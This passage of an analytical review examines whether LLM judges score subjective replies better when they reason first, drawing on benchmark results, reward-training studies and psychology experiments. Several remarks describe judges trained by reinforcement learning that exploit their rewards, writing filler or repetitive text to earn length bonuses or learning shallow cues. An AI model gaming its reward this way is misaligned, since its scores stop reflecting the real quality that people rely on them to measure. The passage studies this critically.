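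The researchers suggest that reasoning first may help the judge understand the task more fully. Their data can't show this because, as they acknowledge, they did not compare the ratings with human ones. Every set also contained problems, so a judge that had become harsher about everything would have produced the same results.

Their prompt also included special rules for the judge, including one to give more weight to aspects with significant issues. When they removed these rules in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the prompts shrank. Perhaps writing out the problems made the judges apply the rules more fully. That would help an evaluator who wanted the rules applied, but it isn't evidence that the scores agree better with human judgement.

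The average squared gap between a judge's scores and human scores has two parts:

mean squared error = (difference between the two means)² + variance of the individual differences

If a judge adds 2.08 to all its scores, only the first part changes. Reasoning first raised GPT-4's mean score on these dialogues from 3.26 to 5.34. This brought it closer to the human mean if human raters would have averaged above the midpoint, 4.30, and moved it further away if they would have averaged below that.

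Chiang and Lee's experiment has the opposite gap because it reports only correlations, which don't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. The models in both experiments all date from 2023 and have no thinking mode.

### Thinking mode on and off

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. The accuracy of the two larger models, in per cent, was:

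| Part of RewardBench | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on | 4B, off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Chat Hard | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Reasoning | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Thinking raised the 4B model's average across the four parts by 10.5 points, and about nine tenths of that came from Chat Hard and Reasoning. There was little left to gain on ordinary Chat pairs, since both modes were right on 93.4% of them. Thinking corrected a wrong verdict on 2.7% of these pairs and made a right one wrong on 1.8%. On Chat Hard, the figures were 22.5% and 4.0%. The pattern was the same in a sample of pairs in 23 languages, where average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5% but accuracy on Chat stayed at about 94%.

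On Safety, a rubric with thinking off did much better than thinking without a rubric. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety labels follow a policy, which a rubric can spell out. They don't report results for a judge that used both a rubric and thinking. The rubric didn't help the smallest model, which scored below 50% on Safety and Chat Hard with thinking on or off.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with three Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench. With thinking on, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model.

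The gains from thinking were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small in safety and knowledge, where thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. The knowledge questions also have right answers, since they are college-level multiple choice. Presumably, longer thinking can help a judge work through a calculation but can't supply a missing fact.

Zhang and colleagues found that thinking used about 19 times as many tokens in the smallest model and 6 times as many in the other two. Jayarao and colleagues reported a much smaller increase for their 4B model, only 1.5 to 2.5 times, but they counted all computation, including reading the prompt, which takes the same amount in either mode. They estimated that the computation for generating text alone rose by a factor of 4 on Chat and 7 on Reasoning. An evaluator who pays mainly for output should expect an increase closer to the larger figures.

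"Non-reasoning" is also a misleading name for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to begin with "a short explanation" when thinking was off and with "an explanation" when it was on. Both were reason-first judges, so the experiment measured what long reasoning adds to a brief rationale. Jayarao and colleagues' baseline was probably reason-first too, because generating its output on Chat took almost a fifth as much computation as reading the prompt, far too much for a one-letter verdict. Neither study shows how thinking compares with a score-only judge.

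### Why thinking helps on some pairs and not on others

Zhang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in individual cases. One is that thinking helps when the judge has to verify something. For example, one JudgeBench problem depends on how many times 7 divides 50!, which is ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8. With thinking off, the judge chose the response with the more detailed explanation, although that response had miscounted the contribution of 49. The judge did the calculation and chose the other response when thinking was on.

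Thinking makes no difference when the better response is obvious. In one example, two responses explained the colour of Mars, one crediting iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge chose the iron oxide response both with and without thinking.

Finally, thinking can hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations. On a question about how to test a patient's sense of vibration, the judge chose the right response with thinking off. With thinking on, it objected that this response hadn't fully explained why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one. It also decided that the response had picked the wrong option, so it chose the other response.

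This example is weaker than it looks. The thinking judge seems to have got the medical question wrong rather than considered too much. With thinking off, the judge may just have been lucky, because it picked the right response partly for being "more detailed", the same preference that misled it on the maths problem.

A judge can verify little in the reply to the bereaved user, so if these patterns apply here too, longer thinking should help the judge less than it would on a maths problem.

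### Sending only some pairs to a thinking judge

Thinking uses many tokens and helps only on some pairs, so Zhang and colleagues built a router, RACER, that decides for each pair whether the judge should think. They ran each judge with and without thinking on about 40,000 training pairs, recording whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. They then trained a small neural network to choose between the two modes from a numerical representation of the question and the two responses, getting as many correct verdicts as possible while keeping average token use within a set limit.

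A router may be used on pairs that differ from its training data. The method therefore gives extra weight during training to pairs on which the router does badly, and can do the same for pairs that cost the most.

The researchers also tested RACER on two Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters, one of them trained to reason. Using the reasoning model on every pair gave 79.9% accuracy and took 4.1 times the compute of never using it. RACER reached 80.4% with 2.5 times the compute. It can beat constant reasoning because it skips reasoning on some of the pairs where reasoning makes the judgement worse. A simpler method, asking the judge whether it needed to think, failed because the Qwen models output "yes" for more than 99% of pairs.

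RACER needs training labels that identify the correct verdict. For emotional support, an evaluator would have to use human votes instead. If verdicts with and without thinking matched those votes about equally often, the router would have little to learn, and it would make sense to leave thinking off.

### Judges trained to reason

The models in these experiments learned to reason mainly by solving problems. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to reason about which response is better. They use reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, a program computes a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

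Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, had the judge give each of two responses a score from 1 to 10. The reward compares these scores with reference scores:

reward = format + relation + absolute + confidence

- Format is 1 if the reasoning and scores are in the required places, and negative if they aren't.
- Relation is 2 if the judge ranks the responses as the reference does, and −1.5 if it doesn't.
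- Absolute is 1 if both scores match exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
- Confidence is 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference.

Suppose the reference gives 6 to the original reply to the bereaved user and 2 to "Cheer up, it was only a dog". A judge that gives 7 and 2 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. A judge that gives 3 and 5 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The judge produces several outputs for the same pair, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, so training favours any text that tends to lead to a rewarded score.

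*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. In a stricter version, the judge got a reward of 1 only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders.

This requires a right verdict for every pair, even when the user's message has no single right answer. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 5,000 came from maths problems, where the worse response had the wrong answer. The other 17,000 came from real messages to chatbots. A language model rewrote each message slightly and answered the new version, and that answer served as the worse response. With the bereaved user, the rewritten message might say that the dog had run away, and the worse response would give tips for finding it. A judge could learn to spot this mismatch without learning anything about whether a reply is kind.

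The J1 researchers tested their judges on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two halves. One contains 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and the other contains 10,200 pairs on which users of Chatbot Arena voted. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Judge | Checkable pairs | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| J1, 8B | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 65.7 | 65.9 |
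| J1, 70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |

The small judge improved by about 4 points on both halves. The large judge gained 7.2 points on checkable pairs but only 0.4 on human preferences, and with 10,200 pairs each figure has a standard error of about 0.5. Training the large judge to reason thus made it much better at finding the correct answer but improved its agreement with people only slightly, if at all.

The baseline here is the same model with only a prompt, so even the larger gains mix the effect of reasoning with that of extra training. Whitehouse and colleagues also list a judge that doesn't reason, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a reward model that outputs only a number. It matched 68.3% of the human preferences, more than the 70B version of J1, but scored only 66.7% on the checkable pairs. It was also trained on 237,000 pairs, more than ten times as many as J1, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect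 of reasoning either.

JudgeLRM offers a closer comparison. Chen, Hu and colleagues took the same Qwen2.5 models and training set, and trained one version to imitate the reference judgements and another with the reward above. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the reward-trained version had higher agreement, at 78.3% versus 73.6% for the 7B model and 77.7% versus 70.6% for the 3B model. These results are the strongest support here for the view that reasoning brings judges closer to people. But the two versions differ in how they learned as well as in whether they reason, and no baseline was trained on the same reward and made to answer immediately.

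The gain over imitation was also larger in areas where more items required reasoning. Across five areas, such as office work and entertainment, the gain rose by about 0.2 points of F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) for each extra percentage point of such items. The fitted line predicts a loss of about 1 point where no items require reasoning. Five areas are too few to rely on that prediction, but it fits what Zhang and colleagues found about thinking mode. When the judge was rewarded with a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, agreement stayed the same and F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

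### Successors in 2026

Later work has applied this kind of training to particular fields. *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges to reason before choosing between two solutions to a programming problem, where running the code can show which is right. *SpeechCritic* (2026) trains a judge on human preferences about speech, a more subjective task, but its results on reasoning mainly concern the quality of the rationales.

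*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning judges on tasks without verifiable answers. The researchers trained both kinds of judge to follow a "gold-standard" judge, then used them to train chatbots. Only the chatbots trained with reasoning judges earned very high rewards from the gold-standard judge.

This is evidence that reasoning matters outside mathematics and code. But the gold standard is a language model, so the experiment measures agreement with a model, not with people. The reasoning judges also needed to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, because reinforcement learning alone was not enough.

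Long reasoning can also use up a judge's token limit before it reaches a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a judge's JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, because this sometimes happened. A comparison between judges can therefore depend on the token limit as well as on the quality of their judgements.

### What RewardBench and JudgeBench can show

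Most of these results measure agreement with a benchmark's labels, and those labels often record which answer is correct, not which one people prefer. JudgeBench has 620 pairs: 308 on college-level knowledge, 149 on reasoning, 90 on mathematics and 73 on coding. In every pair, it is possible to check which answer is better. Doing well on these pairs may require great skill, but the skill is in checking whether difficult answers are correct.

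RewardBench is more mixed, with mathematics and coding making up 48% of its pairs, safety 25% and chat 27%. The 4B Qwen model gained 19 points on mathematics and coding, which would raise its overall score by 9 points even if it gained nothing elsewhere. The safety pairs mostly test whether the judge correctly identifies when a chatbot should refuse a request.

Even the large gain on Chat Hard is only weak evidence of a gain on subjective responses. Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge notices that an attractive answer hasn't followed the instructions. A judge can check that by rereading the instructions.

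These categories can easily mislead. The J1 paper, for example, claims that J1 does better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on "non-verifiable" tasks, citing Chat Hard and Safety. But on the human votes in PPE, surely a better test of this, R1 scored 68.0% and J1 66.3%.

People disagree, which limits how often any judge can match human votes. If 70% of people preferred one response in every pair, a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time. GPT-4o, R1 and the larger J1 all score between 66% and 68% on the PPE votes, so they may already be near the limit. J1's gain of 0.4 points would then be a larger share of the possible improvement than it appears. Estimating the limit would require several votes on each pair.

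LLM judges can nearly agree with one another and still differ from people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people and five configurations of LLM judge compare stories, some of them written by a reasoning model. People preferred the reasoning model's stories 58.0% of the time, while the judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. The one configuration that used chain of thought declared many ties, but even with each tie counted as half a vote, it favoured those stories far more often than people did. Writing out its reasoning didn't bring this judge into line with human readers, but one configuration can't isolate the effect of reasoning, particularly as three of the five used the same Llama model.

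## What changes when there is no single right score?

When a judge grades a maths problem, reasoning helps it find the right answer. The reply to the bereaved user has no single right score, so reasoning can change the score only by changing which features of the reply the judge considers or how much weight it gives them. Psychologists have found that people sometimes make worse judgements when they reason about their own tastes in this way.

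### People who explain their tastes

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one, then compared the ratings with those of experts. According to JoVE, which publishes a teaching version of the experiment, the five jams came 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a *Consumer Reports* ranking of 45 brands by seven trained tasters. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their major.

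The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the students who wrote about their major agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.11 for those who had explained their tastes.

With only five jams, one student's correlation is very noisy. A student who ranked them at random would get 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over about 25 students per group reduces the standard error to about 0.1 for each group and 0.14 for the difference between them. The observed difference of 0.44 is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance, although the study is small.

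In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than the controls did. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. A judge that writes notes on a long list of criteria may likewise end up with totals that are close together.

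Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, describe the proposed cause in more detail. People often can't say exactly why they like something, so they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone might enjoy a Monet but, when asked to explain their opinion of it, find it easiest to say that a haystack is a boring subject. They then give this reason more weight than before and like the painting less. Similarly, it is easy to write that the reply to the bereaved user "makes a practical suggestion", but harder to explain why "Your boss probably means well" might sting.

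The researchers also acknowledge that someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, so their 1993 experiment used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They had 43 women rate two art posters and three humorous ones, then let each woman take one home. Of the 21 controls, 20 chose an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had first written down their reasons. When the researchers phoned about 25 days later, the women who had written down their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by 0.52 on a standardised scale.

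This answers the objection about experts, at least for posters. But the effect may depend on how much people know. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work on politics in which analysing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject but not of people who knew a lot.

The MIT Press Reader disputes the popular lesson that too much thinking is bad. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have partly forgotten the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five people wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is a small sample. The students' ratings also matched their stated reasons closely, perhaps because they expected someone to check.

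Direct replications of the jam study are hard to find. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who wrote JoVE's teaching version, give average correlations of nearly 0.6 and under 0.2, but it's unclear whether these come from new participants. Nalini Ambady found a similar effect when people judged others. Those who had to give reasons did much worse than those who answered immediately, after a distraction or after a delay.

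Whether the effect should carry over to an LLM judge depends on its cause. If the students had forgotten the tastes, a judge should not be affected, because the reply is still in the prompt when it gives its score. But if writing reasons gives more weight to whatever is easy to put into words, a judge could have the same problem. It could perhaps be worse, because the experimenters threw away the students' written reasons before the ratings, while a judge's rationale stays in the text it scores from.

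### Emotion and morality labels

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024), Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues tested whether written reasoning could get a model to adopt other people's judgements on subjective content. The six models labelled texts with emotions, such as joy or anger, or with moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, rather than grading responses. A text could have several labels. Each prompt included examples labelled by people, and in the chain-of-thought version each example also had an expert's reasoning.

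In this study, a model's prior is what it predicts from its general idea of the task, without learning from the examples how these people label texts. The researchers measured this by scrambling the examples, so that each text came with labels and reasoning from other texts, and then recording the model's predictions. The model could still see the format and the possible labels, but not which labels belonged with which texts.

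The researchers then measured how closely the model's normal predictions resembled the prior and the human labels. One of their measures, the Jaccard score, is the number of labels that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose people label a text "sadness", and the model predicts "sadness" and "anger" from both the proper and the scrambled prompt. Its prediction scores 1/2 against the human label and 1 against its prior, because the examples did not change what it predicted for this text.

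The larger models' predictions were closer to their priors than to the human labels, even with chain of thought. Reasoning greatly improved the smallest model's emotion labels but did little for the best models, and it didn't improve the moral labels.

Chain of thought didn't remove the pull of the model's prior because the model's reasoning has a prior too. The larger models mostly reasoned as they would have without the examples. Human annotators still found GPT-4o's reasoning relevant and plausible for 99% of the moral texts, and for 81% when the examples were scrambled. A plausible rationale is therefore poor evidence that a judge has learned the standard in its prompt. An evaluator who includes scored examples could check this by shuffling the scores among them. If the judge's own scores barely change, it isn't learning much from the examples.

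The comparison may exaggerate the pull, because two runs of the same model will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a set of noisy human labels, even if the model learns something from the examples. The test also used only 100 texts from each dataset. The models were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT from before thinking mode, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

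Newer studies of social understanding give mixed results on whether thinking before answering helps. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intent, where they have to look past the literal meaning, but hurt on some other questions, where the first answer was right and further reasoning led to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or want. Models often picked one of the answer options and justified it instead of working out the answer first. These questions all have right answers, so neither study tests judgements on which people can reasonably disagree. But a judge given a scale from 1 to 5 could also pick a score and then write reasons for it.

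### Yes-or-no verdicts at Netflix

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested newer models as judges on real data from Netflix. The judges answered yes or no to four kinds of question:

- Does a user's query break the sensitivity guidelines?
- Does a generated response comply with them?
- Does the text of a response address the query adequately?
- Does the title recommended in a response address the query?

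Human annotators had answered the same questions using Netflix's rubrics. The researchers compared a score-only prompt with two reason-first prompts, one that asked for an explanation before the answer and one that put the reasons and the answer in separate marked fields. They tested two proprietary models, which they call Frontier-LLM and Frontier-Reasoner, and ran the second at low and high reasoning effort.

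Their measure was macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for the yes and no verdicts and averages the two, so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the commoner one. The proprietary models scored as follows:

| Judge and protocol | Query sensitivity | Response sensitivity | Text quality | Title quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-LLM, score-only | 0.901 | 0.622 | 0.892 | 0.513 |
| Frontier-LLM, explanation first | 0.893 | 0.605 | 0.884 | 0.517 |
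| Frontier-LLM, separate fields | 0.887 | 0.619 | 0.876 | 0.520 |
| Frontier-Reasoner, low effort | 0.895 | 0.564 | 0.882 | 0.503 |
| Frontier-Reasoner, high effort | 0.874 | 0.580 | 0.863 | 0.502 |

Reasoning first lowered Frontier-LLM's score on three of the four tasks, by at most 0.017. The paper doesn't report the size of the test sets. An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 items would have a standard error of about 0.01, so some of these differences could easily be noise. Dong and colleagues report that scores varied little over five runs, but they used the same items and greedy decoding each time, so this doesn't show how much scores would vary with different items.

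The scores on title quality are hard to interpret. The proprietary models scored between 0.502 and 0.520, while random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the items deserved a yes, and less if the classes were unequal.

Frontier-Reasoner scored lower than the score-only Frontier-LLM on every task, but these are different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing Frontier-Reasoner's own high-effort and low-effort settings is cleaner. High effort was worse than low effort on query sensitivity and text quality, better on response sensitivity, and about the same on title quality.

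The researchers also tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters each:

| Judge and protocol | Query sensitivity | Response sensitivity | Text quality | Title quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, score-only | 0.707 | 0.555 | 0.402 | 0.505 |
| Mistral, reason-first | 0.724 | 0.646 | 0.465 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5, score-only | 0.748 | 0.561 | 0.458 | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5, reason-first | 0.805 | 0.520 | 0.512 | 0.539 |

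With reasoning first, Mistral improved on every task, while Qwen improved on two and got worse on two. Counting the separate-fields prompt for Frontier-LLM, reasoning first improved performance in 7 of 12 comparisons, and the largest gains were much bigger than the largest losses. The paper is therefore right that reasoning "frequently" makes judges worse, but in its own results reasoning helped at least as often. For Frontier-LLM, the safest conclusion is that reasoning brought no clear benefit.

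Dong and colleagues suggest that models trained heavily on mathematics apply rigid, proof-like reasoning to questions that don't suit it, whereas Mistral reasons more flexibly. This is possible, but Mistral and Qwen differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't measure how rigidly either model reasoned. Mistral may have had more room to improve because it started with lower scores on every task.

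### The result with majority voting

The most striking loss from reasoning was on response sensitivity under majority voting, where the researchers sampled eight verdicts per item and took the most common one. Frontier-LLM scored 0.690 without reasoning, 0.593 with an explanation first and 0.574 with separate fields for reasons and answer. The 0.116 gap between the highest and lowest scores is far larger than any gap between the model's single-verdict scores.

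The paper suggests that voting reinforces unhelpful reasoning. This can happen because voting, like averaging, reduces noise but doesn't correct the mistakes a judge usually makes. If a judge gets an item right in 60% of runs, the majority of eight votes, with ties settled by a coin toss, will be right 71% of the time. If the judge gets it right in 40% of runs, the majority will be right only 29% of the time.

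But this explanation doesn't fit the other results very well. Voting raised Frontier-Reasoner's score from 0.564 to 0.615 at low effort and from 0.580 to 0.623 at high effort, although that model reasons too. Voting also raised the score-only judge's score from 0.622 to 0.690, and the paper doesn't explain why. It should have made little difference, because greedy decoding already outputs the judge's most probable verdict, and the most common of eight sampled verdicts will usually be the same one. This rise accounts for more than half of the gap, so it would be unwise to rely on the gap until someone reproduces it.

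### Training a judge to reason about such tasks

Dong and colleagues then tried to improve the open models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. They gave a reward of 1 when a verdict matched the human label and 0 otherwise. They began with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm.

Mistral improved on all four tasks. Qwen got worse on three, including query sensitivity, where its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749, almost exactly what it had scored before training when it didn't reason. Two variants of the algorithm gave similar results. Qwen's outputs also got shorter, from about 300 tokens to 170 on query sensitivity. The researchers call this reasoning collapse and say that the model learned to guess instead of deliberating.

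"Collapse" is a strong word for outputs that still contained 170 tokens. The paper says the outputs got shorter because guessing earned at least as much reward with fewer tokens. But the reward didn't penalise length, so saving tokens can't explain the change on its own. Either the shorter outputs were right slightly more often, or something in the algorithm favoured them.

The researchers tried three ways of keeping the reasoning long. Rewarding length for its own sake made Qwen produce repetitive nonsense up to its limit of 8,192 tokens, and its score on query sensitivity fell to 0.210. Penalising outputs shorter than 1,000 tokens produced coherent filler and a score of 0.760. The successful version rewards length only when the verdict is right. If L is the number of tokens, then:

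reward = 1 + 0.0002 × L, for a right verdict with L below 1,000

reward = 1, for a right verdict with L of 1,000 or more

reward = 0, for a wrong verdict

A correct verdict earns a reward of 1.034 after 170 tokens and 1.196 after 980, but only 1 after 1,000, which would explain why Qwen learned to write about 980 tokens. With training, its score rose to 0.851 on query sensitivity and from 0.539 to 0.572 on title quality.

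This shows that training can preserve long reasoning without making the verdicts worse. It doesn't show that the reasoning caused the improvement, because the paper reports no score-only judge trained on the same labels. Such a judge might also have reached 0.851. Rewarding longer reasoning doesn't reliably help, since JudgeLRM found that a bonus for it lowered F1.

### One judge with 1,500 personas

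The researchers also had Frontier-LLM judge the items while playing each of 1,500 personas from a public roleplay dataset. It wrote a short rationale in character before giving its verdict. On one of the sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On title quality, it ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65.

Dong and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors come from using the wrong style of reasoning, and that a system could correct them by choosing a suitable persona for each query. They have not built such a system. They used the same labels to pick the best persona and to score it, so the best of 1,500 personas will look good partly by luck.

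How much luck matters depends on the number of items, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose every persona had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors. With 100 items, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the best and worst of 1,500 personas would typically differ by about 0.34, close to the observed range of 0.38. With 1,000 items, the range would be only about 0.1. Personas that share one underlying model also share many of its errors, so luck probably produces less spread than this. The best persona should still be tested on new items before anyone relies on it.

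The paper also doesn't identify which sensitivity task it used. The best persona beat Frontier-LLM's ordinary score-only result if the task was response sensitivity (0.622), but did worse than it if the task was query sensitivity (0.901).

Personas don't isolate the effect of reasoning either. An instruction to judge like a strict moderator can change the verdict directly, whatever the model writes first. The experiment does show that the same model can apply very different standards when given the same rubric. Some of the personas may be careless, but others may disagree with Netflix's annotators as two reasonable people would.

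### Describing a response and weighing its qualities

Two raters can see the same things in a reply and still score it differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate perception from prioritisation. Perception is how a judge compares two responses on attributes such as clarity or level of detail, and prioritisation is how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice.

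Twenty-one LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses overall and, separately, on 87 attributes. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two suggestions for a home workout. All 19 agreed that one was more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer agreed that the other was more insightful.

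The 85.9% figure leaves out two judges with severe position bias and counts only comparisons in which each judge being compared kept its answer when the responses swapped order. Including the two biased judges lowers it to 83.6%. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer only 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of their overall disagreement therefore comes from perceiving the responses differently, and probably from mistakes.

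A small human study had a similar result. On 21 pairs, seven people agreed with one another on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. But the researchers had picked these pairs because models disagreed about them, and the study covered only 55 attribute comparisons.

To estimate a judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its overall choice from its attribute comparisons:

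probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The constant b represents any general preference for A or B, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Two judges can describe a pair of replies identically and still prefer different ones. For example, let A be the original reply to the bereaved user, and let B be "I'm so sorry about your dog. That was a hurtful thing for your boss to say." Let b = 0, and suppose both judges agree that A is more practical (d₁ = 1) and that B acknowledges the user's feelings better (d₂ = −1). If the first judge gives practicality a weight of 1 and acknowledgement a weight of 2, it chooses A with probability σ(1 − 2) = 0.27. If the second judge reverses these weights, it chooses A with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73.

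Each real judge's fitted weights were reproducible when the researchers fitted them to different parts of the data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. These weights describe a judge's choices but don't show how it computes them.

Different priorities explain only some of the disagreement between judges. When two judges had clear answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases, compared with 26% across the whole collection. So judges that describe the responses the same way usually choose the same winner, although these pairs may also have been easier to judge.

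An evaluator can use the fitted weights to adapt a judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from a dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict, the gain was 4.0 points. A rubric can name the criteria but still leave the judge to decide how to weigh them against each other. In a test of four judges, fitting weights for six important attributes worked better than listing them in a rubric for three judges and about equally well for the fourth.

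Cao and colleagues didn't test whether writing reasons changes a judge's weights, but an evaluator could use their method to do so by fitting the same judge's weights twice, once from its score-only choices and once from its reason-first choices. If the explanation for the jam study applies to judges, reasoning should increase the weight of attributes that are easy to put into words, such as practicality, and reduce the weight of attributes like tone.

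### Why a majority label is a poor target

Even if reasoning changes how a judge weighs different qualities, we need a standard to say that the new weighting is better. Most of these studies use a single human label for each item, often the one that most raters chose. A majority label works well when the minority has made a mistake, such as overlooking that the dog died, but less well when raters understand the reply the same way and care about different things.

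The majority preference can change with the panel. Suppose 60% of competent raters prefer B to A. A panel of five will have a majority for B only 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the response most competent raters prefer will disagree with the panel's label on 32% of such items, even though it made no mistakes. An evaluator who adjusts the judge to match the labels will partly fit it to who happened to be on the panel.

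A larger panel fixes this, but the majority may still follow a standard that no rater holds. Imagine three raters who each rank a warm reply, a practical reply and a brief one:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warm | Practical | Brief |
| 2 | Practical | Brief | Warm |
| 3 | Brief | Warm | Practical |

Two of the three raters prefer the warm reply to the practical one, two prefer the practical reply to the brief one, and two prefer the brief reply to the warm one. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A pointwise judge gives each reply one number, so it can match at most two of these three majority labels, however much it reasons before scoring.

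*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) looked for a related problem in the emotion and morality datasets. Different annotators can be in the majority on different texts, so the combined labels may be less consistent than any one person's. The study put either one annotator's labels or the combined labels in the prompt, then tested how well the models predicted that same set of labels. Without chain of thought, the combined labels were among the hardest to predict, ranking on average at the 22nd percentile. The models also tended to do better with annotators who disagreed with the majority.

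The evidence is correlational and comes from few annotators. The researchers ran fewer experiments with chain of thought and found no clear pattern in them. They also conclude that combining labels doesn't fully explain the gap between these models and the best specialised systems. But the results suggest that an LLM judge can behave more like one particular rater than like the group average, which fits what Cao and colleagues found about priorities.

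Human labels also favor different qualities in different datasets. In *JudgeProfile*, longer answers tended to win in one reference dataset and lose in another. The same reason-first judge, if it rewards detail, could therefore appear better on the first dataset and worse on the second.

Comparing verdicts with a majority label can also miss sharpening, where reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities toward 0 or 1. Suppose 60% of raters say that a reply acknowledges the user's feelings. A judge might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 when it only scores, and 0.95 when it writes a rationale first. Both match the majority label, but if the target is the share of raters who said yes, the first has no error and the second is off by 0.35. Dong and colleagues compared each verdict with a single label, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning had this effect on the Netflix judges. They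 also don't report how often the human annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error any judge could have avoided.

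## Are reason-first scores more consistent?

Human labels are a shaky target for subjective responses, so it is tempting to assess a judge by its consistency instead, which an evaluator can measure without any labels. But "consistent" can mean four different things:

- Repeatability: the judge gives the same score when it grades the same response again with the same prompt.
- Order consistency: the judge prefers the same response after the two responses swap places.
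- Transitivity: the judge's preferences don't run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- Agreement between judges: different models give the same response the same score.

### What a rationale could do to each

A rationale could make repeated scores more or less alike. If the judge always checks whether the reply to the bereaved user mentions the dog, it will find each time that it doesn't, and the scores may converge. But if the judge interprets the reply differently from run to run, the scores will spread out, even though sharpening makes the judge look confident in each run.

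Writing notes on both replies before scoring could make the scores depend less on the order of the replies, because the notes give the judge a basis for scoring besides position. However, judges tend to discuss the replies in the order they appear, so the order can also affect the notes.

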